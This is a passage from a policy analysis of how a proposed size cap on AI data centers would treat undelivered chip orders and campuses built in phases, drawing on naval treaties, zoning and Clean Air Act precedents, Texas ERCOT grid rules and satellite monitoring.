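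An exemption for goods in transit would help a chip buyer less than a grain trader, whose deal is complete once the ship arrives. C's owner could receive a truckload of racks that was on the road on the cut-off date and still have no right to switch them on. The exemption would spare truck drivers and customs officers some confusion but would have little effect on the campus's final size.

### Why stock may deserve no credit

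Hughes's 1921 plan did not protect materials stockpiled for new ships. The new Japanese ships it listed for scrapping included two battle cruisers, the Atago and the Takao, for which Japan had assembled some material but not laid keels. Hughes grouped them with ships already on the building ways, and separately listed eight planned ships that Japan was to abandon. His plan also barred navies from making parts for a new ship before it was authorized. Guns and armor took a long time to make, so a navy with a store of them could have started building well ahead of its rivals once the limits ended.

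E closely resembles the Atago, with expensive material on the way and no structure to put it in. The comparison is weaker on cost because Japan could do little with plates cut for one battle cruiser, while E's chips would work in any suitable data center. Under a cap that limits only the size of each site, the owner could send them to a smaller campus or sell them. C's concrete shell can't move, so its owner has a better case for relief than someone whose only investment is an order.

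Moving the chips would be harder if many developers had to do it at once. Together, the 40 largest campuses under construction would exceed a 400 MW limit by at least 8 GW. Equipping 8 GW costs about $240 billion, more than Nvidia's data center business sold in its last two quarters. Smaller sites would need spare power and cooling to take all that hardware, and both are scarce. But the shortage of chips would help sellers. In Statementdog's *輝達 (NVDA) 2027 Q2 法說會逐字稿*, a transcript of Nvidia's August earnings call, the company forecasts about 70 percent growth in its next fiscal year and says that supply is limiting that growth. Many buyers would presumably be glad to take over a canceled order. The owners of C and E might therefore lose months and some of the price, but probably not most of the $10.4 billion.

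The case for counting orders is therefore weak under a size cap. It is stronger under the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill, but even there, refunding part of the order would help the owner nearly as much as permission to build, without adding computing power.

### Tracking chips from the factory

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, has drafted a treaty called *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition that locates existing AI chips, tracks new ones from production and monitors how owners use them. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. Sixteen such chips cost about $500,000 in 2025.

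Large data centers would stay where they are, but the owner of a smaller cluster might have to move it into a bigger facility and use it remotely, as cloud customers already do. The notes on the treaty at If Anyone Builds It suggest phasing sites in by size. Governments would have 10 days to declare every data center with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents, then another 30 days for those above 10,000, and so on. Starting with the largest sites, which satellites and electricity records make hard to hide, would give inspectors time to build up their capacity. The notes acknowledge that the delay would also give a government time to hide chips.

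With hardware like Abilene's, 100,000 H100-equivalents draw about 80 MW. The 300 MW running on the invented campus would fall into the 10-day group. C and E have no chips to declare, but inspectors would track the ordered chips from the factory to whichever monitored site received them.

That would make it much less important what counts as an order. The owner would gain nothing by signing a contract before a deadline, because the chips would face the same rules whenever they were ordered or delivered. Chips are also worth watching more closely than buildings. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue that inspectors may miss a secret data center, whereas only a few companies make the chips. They add that developers are learning to spread the training of one model over many sites.

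Arms control offers a precedent for monitoring what leaves a factory. Under the 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors lived outside a Soviet missile plant at Votkinsk to check that it was not shipping a banned missile whose first stage resembled that of a permitted one. Soviet inspectors monitored a plant in Utah. A later treaty kept the Americans at Votkinsk until 2009. The New START treaty gave every long-range missile its own identification number, so that each side could follow it between bases. Monitoring a factory in Taiwan that makes chips for American companies' data centers in Texas would require a third government's cooperation, and inspectors would have to number millions of chips rather than hundreds of missiles.

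MIRI's system sets no size limit for monitored facilities, so it includes no guidance on applying a cap to each site. In one respect it works against a cap, because it gathers chips into fewer places. Some of those places may need more capacity to house chips from smaller sites, which could mean finishing C or even building E. A government that wanted both MIRI's system and a cap would have to work out which monitored sites had room under the limit before it told anyone to move chips.

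It is also unclear whether boxed chips count. The notes define a cluster as a set of interconnected chips, which chips in a warehouse are not. But the main proposal limits "large concentrations of chips," which seems to cover a warehouse. Drafters would need to settle this early, since an unmonitored store could equip C within months if the treaty collapsed.

### What makes an order hard to rely on

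Nvidia has warned investors in its annual reports that most of its sales rest on purchase orders that customers can generally cancel, change or delay with little notice and no penalty. Some of the newest contracts are probably much firmer, given how much Nvidia has promised its own suppliers. But a rule that protected any order would reward a developer for signing an order it could cancel without penalty after the cut-off. The tax rules on solar farms addressed a similar problem by not treating a contract as binding if it capped the buyer's damages below 5 percent of the price. For C's chips, 5 percent would be $260 million.

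A minimum penalty works less well when the seller has a financial stake in the buyer's project. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Nvidia had guaranteed up to $108.5 billion of other companies' obligations, mostly to support a campus in Ohio that will house Nvidia hardware leased to OpenAI. This is ordinary vendor finance on an unusual scale, and nothing suggests that the orders are shams. But a seller that would lose heavily if the project stopped has an interest in helping the buyer qualify. It might write a severe penalty into the contract and privately agree not to collect it. To guard against this, officials could require the buyer to pay a large sum into an independent account, and could make false statements about side agreements a crime.

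Outsiders cannot check most of these contracts. According to Game Industry Library, four unnamed customers accounted for 65 percent of the money Nvidia's direct customers owed it in October 2025. Nvidia gave no shipment count for Vera Rubin, its newest system (Blackwood 2026, *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion*). Public estimates are too rough to make up for the missing information. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives uncertainty ranges whose high end is often about twice the low end. It also counts chips by maker and model, so it could not be used to settle a dispute about one building.

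If undelivered orders count, a confidential register would help. Buyers would file the contract, the proof of payment and the name of the building by the cut-off date, and sellers would file their own copies. An order missing from either set would not count. Without a filing requirement, a company could backdate a contract months later, and a regulator would have trouble proving it.

Naming the building matters because big buyers can easily move chips between sites. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. Any of them could use an order to protect E, send the chips to a campus that was already running, and then order more for E. To prevent this, E would have to lose its protection when the chips went elsewhere. The owner could still deliver them to a smaller site under the cap, and a regulator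 would have no reason to object.

Diversion abroad would be more serious if only some countries had a cap. The United States has received 72 percent of global computing capacity since 2022 and China about 10 percent, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. An American cap would therefore reach most of the market, but chips turned away from C could help fill a larger campus in a country without one. Many such sales already require export licenses, and officials could check those licenses against the list of canceled orders.

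Another problem is that an order may not fix how much computing power it will deliver, because newer chips are more powerful. In the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, shipments of Google's chips through its partner Broadcom rose about 65 percent by number, to roughly 800,000, but their total computing power doubled, so the average chip was about 20 percent more powerful than in the previous quarter. A contract for a fixed number of chips can deliver more computing power if the seller substitutes a newer model. A contract in gigawatts, like OpenAI's with AMD, delivers more with every new generation of chips.

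Building C's 200 MW would provide about 250,000 H100-equivalents with Abilene's chips and nearly twice that with Shackelford's. A cap in megawatts would allow the owner to switch to the faster chips. Under a cap on computing speed, a register that recorded only "200 MW for building C" would let the owner nearly double the protected computing speed. The entry would need to include the chip model and quantity, or a ceiling on total computing speed, and an owner who accepted a faster model would have to install fewer chips.

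## How to treat a campus that is switched on in phases

The tables so far list each building on the invented campus separately. The campus's owner would probably object that it is one project, planned as a whole and running since building A switched on. Neighbors could answer that E is an empty lot, regardless of who owns the building next door. To settle this, a law has to specify whether a building, a campus or a number of megawatts must qualify by the cut-off date.

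### Campuses that run while they grow

Epoch AI's opening dates for the eight buildings at Abilene give these totals:

| Date | Buildings running | Running | Under construction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late September 2025 | 1 | 103 MW | 721 MW |
| End of December 2025 | 2 | 206 MW | 618 MW |
| End of May 2026 | 4 | 412 MW | 412 MW |
| Mid-September 2026 | 6 | 618 MW | 206 MW |
| Early November 2026 | 8 | 824 MW | None |

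In January 2026 the campus was running at about half the size that a 400 MW cap would allow, and by June it was slightly over the cap.

Colossus 2 in Memphis grew faster. Elon Musk announced in January 2026 that it was the first gigawatt training cluster in operation, but Epoch AI's analysts examined satellite images and found cooling for only about 350 MW. By late November, Epoch AI put the site's computing equipment at 1,246 MW. The company started with an existing warehouse, so much of the growth came from adding racks and chillers to existing buildings. A rule based only on when each building went up would miss most of that growth.

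Amazon's campus for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, is unfinished. The New York Times reported in June 2025 that seven buildings were up and that Amazon planned around 30, with a total draw of 2.2 GW. The campus now has 1,037 MW of computing equipment, which with cooling probably accounts for a little over half of the planned power.

Later phases can also stall when no law requires it. Epoch AI's *Methodology* notes that Microsoft paused construction on the second phase of its Fairwater data center in Wisconsin in January 2025. An official who visited during the pause would have had trouble telling whether the phase was under way or abandoned.

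### Four rules for the same campus

The most generous rule would let one running building protect everything in the approved plan. If the county had approved the hypothetical campus as a whole, building A would protect B, C, D and E, and the site would reach 1,000 MW. This rule would reward a developer for drawing up a very large plan and switching on one building quickly. At New Carlisle, it would protect more than 20 buildings that had not gone up when the Times visited.

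A second approach is to judge each building alone. If physical work is the qualifying step, C and D go ahead, E stops, and the campus ends at 800 MW. The drafting needs care, because "each building alone" could also be read as a rule for measuring size. No building on the campus exceeds 200 MW, so a 400 MW cap applied to each one separately would not stop any of them. A workable law would add up the capacity of the whole campus to decide whether it is over the cap, and look at single buildings only to decide which of them may be finished.

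Officials could instead freeze the site at the power energized on the cut-off date. The invented campus has 300 MW running, which is under the cap, so the owner could still fill B and reach 400 MW, as under the strict rule. The freeze makes a difference only at campuses that are already over the cap, which keep what they have. It also makes the exact date matter a great deal. Abilene would have kept 618 MW if the cut-off had been September 10, 2026, and 824 MW if it had been about seven weeks later. At Epoch AI's prices, the difference is $7.8 billion of buildings and chips, so a developer in that position would pay a great deal to switch on early.

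The last option is to protect the total capacity officials had approved by the cut-off date and set a deadline for switching on each phase. Buildings A to D have permits, so the invented campus could reach 800 MW. With nine months for C and eighteen for D, C would finish comfortably, while D would have a few months to spare at best. If D missed its deadline, the campus would end at 600 MW. The law would have to cancel a late building's megawatts, because otherwise the owner could move them to C by fitting denser racks.

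| Rule | Invented campus | Abilene, cut-off in mid-January 2026 | Abilene, cut-off on September 10, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One running building protects the approved plan | 1,000 MW | 824 MW | 824 MW |
| Each building needs its own physical work | 800 MW | 824 MW | 824 MW |
| Site frozen at its energized power, or at the cap if that is higher | 400 MW | 400 MW | 618 MW |
| Approved total, with a deadline for each phase | 600 or 800 MW | 824 MW | 824 MW |

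Only the freeze would have limited Abilene. Its builders had started all eight buildings by January 2026 and finished the last within ten months, so they would have met any reasonable physical-work test or deadline. The choice among the other three rules matters mainly for campuses like New Carlisle, whose owners plan far more than they have begun.

### When the first phase protects the rest

Zoning courts have heard the owner's argument many times, usually from housing developers. Avco, the California developer without a building permit, relied on the $2 million it had spent on roads and drains. The state's Supreme Court worried that if such work gave a developer the right to put up the buildings, the first roads would lock in the zoning of any large planned development. By that reasoning, an access road and a substation big enough for all five buildings on the invented campus would not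 protect E, whereas C and D have permits and construction of their own.

A New York appeals court reached a different result in *Telimar Homes v. Miller* (1961). The builder had planned a subdivision in several sections and had put in roads and drainage with the whole tract in mind. The town then required larger lots. The court protected the later sections too, because all the sections were part of a single plan. Under that reasoning, the oversized substation would be the best evidence for E's owner.

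North Carolina, across the state line from York County and its unresolved QTS campus, settles the matter by statute. When a local government approves the site plan for the first phase of a large project, the whole project keeps the land-use rules in force that day for seven years. The site must cover at least 25 acres and have a master plan showing the type and intensity of use in each phase. Texas fixes the rules even earlier, at a project's first permit application, under Chapter 245.

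North Carolina's seven-year period is nearly three times as long as Abilene took to build from bare ground, so a cap that copied it would restrain few projects that developers seriously intended to finish. The requirement to state each phase's intensity is more useful. County plans usually measure intensity in floor area, but denser racks can fit several times as much computing into the same floor, so a plan would have to state megawatts to protect a later phase under a cap.

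### The 18-month rule for each phase

The US Clean Air Act comes closer to a ready-made rule for phases. Under the federal rules for large new sources of pollution, a construction permit lapses if the owner does not begin building within 18 months or stops for that long. If a project is approved in phases, the limit on stopping does not apply to the gaps between them, but each phase must begin within 18 months of the start date that regulators approved for it.

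Suppose E had such a permit, with a start date one year after the cut-off. Its developer could wait until 30 months after the cut-off to break ground. If construction then went as quickly as it did for Abilene's first building, E would begin running almost four years after the cap took effect. Regulators can also extend the 18 months if the owner justifies the extension.

The 18-month limit on starting each phase was written for power plants and refineries, where 18 months is a short delay. The first building at Abilene went from cleared land to running chips in less time. Because the rule covers only when a phase starts, a developer could meet it with a few weeks of digging and then work slowly, although the permit does require completion within a "reasonable time." A facility cap would work better with shorter deadlines for switching on each phase. It should also take the schedule from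 documents the developer filed before anyone proposed the cap, because a developer who writes the schedule afterwards can set the last phase as late as it likes.

Another part of the same rules is a better model. At least 18 months before each independent phase begins, regulators review whether the pollution controls they approved earlier are still the best available, and they can require better ones. The later phase can still go ahead, but it may have to meet a newer standard. A cap could likewise let D's owner finish the building but require the building to meet the inspection and monitoring rules in force when it switches on.

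### Building before the permit arrives

The Clean Air Act also generally requires a company to get a permit before it can "begin actual construction" on a major source of pollution. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) long read this phrase broadly, so pouring foundations or putting up a structure to house polluting equipment without a permit could count as a violation.

In September 2025 the EPA told air regulators in Maricopa County, Arizona, that the builder of a chip factory could put up parts that would emit nothing before it received its permit. The agency also announced that it would narrow the definition of construction in its rules. *Policymakers Consider Temporary Pause on AI Data Center Construction*, published by the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke in May 2026, still listed that change as something the EPA "may" do.

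The difference would be large for data centers, because the computer halls emit nothing. The pollution comes from diesel backup generators and, at some sites, gas turbines. Under the narrow reading, a developer could clear the land, pour the foundations of the halls, put up the shell and install chillers without an air permit. It would have to wait for the permit only to install the generators and turbines, and the pads and pipes that serve them. The developer would be building at its own risk, since regulators could still refuse the permit.

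This would remove one of the permits that slow a rush to pour foundations before a cut-off date. The effect would be smaller where a data center limits its generators' running hours to stay below the major-source threshold, because state rules then decide what may be built before a permit is issued, and some states are stricter.

It would also make the EPA's phrase a poor choice for a facility cap. Building C could have walls, a roof and all its chillers and still not have begun "actual construction" in the agency's sense if its generators had not arrived. A cap that protected only buildings that had begun construction, and used the federal definition, would exclude C on a technicality. If drafters instead defined the start of construction by foundations, D would qualify even though regulators had not yet ruled on the turbines meant to power it.

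### Texas and the second half of a campus

Texas has had to decide which later phases keep their place, though in a queue for grid power rather than under a cap. A 2025 state law, Senate Bill 6, set disclosure and curtailment duties for power users of 75 MW or more, according to Troutman Pepper Locke (2026). When requests overwhelmed the queue, the grid operator, ERCOT, replaced its project-by-project studies with a single group study called Batch Zero. ERCOT (2026) adopted rules for Batch Zero that set a cut-off date of July 10, 2026.

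A site that had switched on any of its load by that date counts as "base load," which needs no further study. For sites connected since March 2022, ERCOT includes the later steps in the site's load commissioning plan, a schedule of how many megawatts it will add and when. The plan has to match earlier studies and agreements, and ERCOT uses a lower figure if the owner reported one for the state's 2026 transmission plan. This treatment is close to the rule that one running building protects the campus. If building A had been running in Texas on July 10, and the owner's studies and agreements covered all five buildings, building E would have kept its place even if its lot was still empty.

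Sites that had not switched on must meet stricter requirements to qualify as base load, and there are two routes. The first requires the developer to have ordered all equipment that takes 18 months or more to arrive, and to have ordered work to begin on the grid connection. A developer that will not use the power itself also needs a customer with a binding contract of at least five years. The second requires every discretionary local approval, plus binding contracts for all the construction and the substation. Both require land, completed studies and money for grid upgrades, which is $50,000 per megawatt when ERCOT's utilities have no better estimate.

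Projects that fall short can still enter Batch Zero as load to be studied if they have some earlier study approval, a claim on land and the same security of $50,000 per megawatt. For E, the security would be $10 million, for a building that costs $7.6 billion with its chips. These projects cannot plan to switch on before January 1, 2028. Any project that misses these tests must wait for a later process.

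A cut-off of this kind can divide a single project. Arushi Sharma Frank, an energy lawyer, gives an example in *Texas Approves Batch Zero Rules and Speed to Power Framework (PCLR)* (2026). On June 18, a developer's lawyer told the state's utility commission that 250 MW of his client's project was eligible but the other 150 MW was not, because a review was unfinished. He asked the commission to make ERCOT complete the review before July 10. The commission approved the rules without adopting his request. In March, Crusoe, which developed the Abilene campus, had complained in its *PGRR Comments* (2026) that the draft was unfair to developers that had already committed large sums under ERCOT's older process. Both objections rest on reliance, as a vested-rights claim does, but ERCOT's test depends on documents and dates and leaves little room for a judge to weigh good faith.

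Adding 75 MW or more to an existing facility triggers ERCOT's study process, as does connecting a large site to a different circuit. An owner could presumably add 70 MW without a study, though ERCOT might object to a series of such additions. A cap with a similar allowance would need to add up all the increases since the cut-off date.

Governor Abbott's August audit interrupted this process before ERCOT had told anyone how it had classified their projects. Cobler's *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data center proposals* (2026) reported that the audit covered 250 to 300 projects with about 200 GW of demand, more than twice the grid's record peak. ERCOT also planned to question sites between 25 and 75 MW, which total nearly 8.8 GW, according to Gibson Dunn's *What Governor Abbott’s Data Center Audit Directive Means for ERCOT* (2026). The law firm stressed that the order was not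 a moratorium on development, but Seyfarth, another law firm, noted that the governor's office called it a pause on all pending connection requests.

ERCOT sent out conditional classifications on September 3, and developers had three business days to dispute them, according to Baker Botts' *ERCOT Batch Zero* (2026). Walton (2026) reported in *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December* that the operator hoped to finish the audit by December. A project that made a materially false statement or ignored ERCOT's questions would lose its place.

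Even base load status guarantees only that planners will count a later building's demand, not that the building may switch on. The last two buildings at Abilene came online around November 1, three months into the audit. That fits a rule that favors campuses already running, but Abilene also has gas turbines on site, which may have supplied the power.

### Telling one phase from the next

A rule based on phases works only if inspectors can tell which buildings are running. Much of the evidence is visible from above. AI buildings give off so much heat that their cooling equipment usually sits outside or on the roof, in rows of units with fans. Diesel generators stand in lines beside the halls, and a substation sits nearby. Epoch AI's analysts buy satellite images to see when the land was cleared, when each roof went on and when the chillers arrived, and they sometimes use thermal images from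 drones to tell whether a building is running. SynMax, a company that sells this kind of monitoring, used thermal drone images to confirm that parts of Abilene were running. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, suggests satellite images as one way to verify future AI agreements.

Estimating how much power a building uses is harder. Epoch AI finds that about 80 percent of its estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure. A campus it estimates at 400 MW could plausibly be anywhere from about 290 to 560 MW, so a freeze at 400 MW could not be enforced with satellite images alone. For Abilene, its analysts had six sources with figures from 139 to 190 MW for each building's total draw, and they settled on 147 MW. Misidentifying equipment can cause much larger errors. The analysts first estimated 1.5 GW for a Fairwater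 building in Wisconsin because they mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. Amazon's standard data centers have no obvious cooling fans outside.

Satellite images cannot show how many racks a building holds, so the hypothetical building B would look the same half full as full. A meter would show the difference better, but an average reading would not be enough to determine capacity. Epoch AI estimates that data centers draw 60 to 80 percent of their capacity on average, so a campus averaging 300 MW could have a capacity of anywhere from 375 to 500 MW. Inspectors would need the peak reading or a count of the racks.

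An owner could blur the phases through the power supply. If one substation or gas plant serves the whole campus, the meter at the gate shows only the total load. Before the cut-off date, the owner could also run a temporary cable from A to C, switch on a few racks and call C energized. A stricter definition would require a building to draw a substantial load through its own permanent supply for, say, 30 days. Separate meters would make that easy to check and would cost very little compared with a building.

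On-site generation can hide a phase from the grid operator. ERCOT told Utility Dive that sites with no grid connection would generally fall outside its process, though they might still have to register with the state. If a developer kept A and B on the grid and ran D on its own turbines, ERCOT's records would understate the size of the campus. A regulator would have to collect fuel or generator data as well as utility bills.

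Network links determine whether several buildings can work as one machine, but Epoch AI ignores them when it decides which nearby buildings form one data center. Under a network test, an owner could leave the buildings unconnected until inspectors had gone and then lay fiber between them in a few weeks. The test could also reach too far, since Microsoft has linked its Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta, hundreds of miles apart, to train models together. An owner could defeat a test based only on ownership by selling D and E to a separate company and renting them back. Counting all AI buildings within a fixed distance, whoever owns them, would be harder to evade, though it could put two unrelated companies under one limit. They would then have to divide 400 MW, and the one that had switched on first would have the stronger claim.
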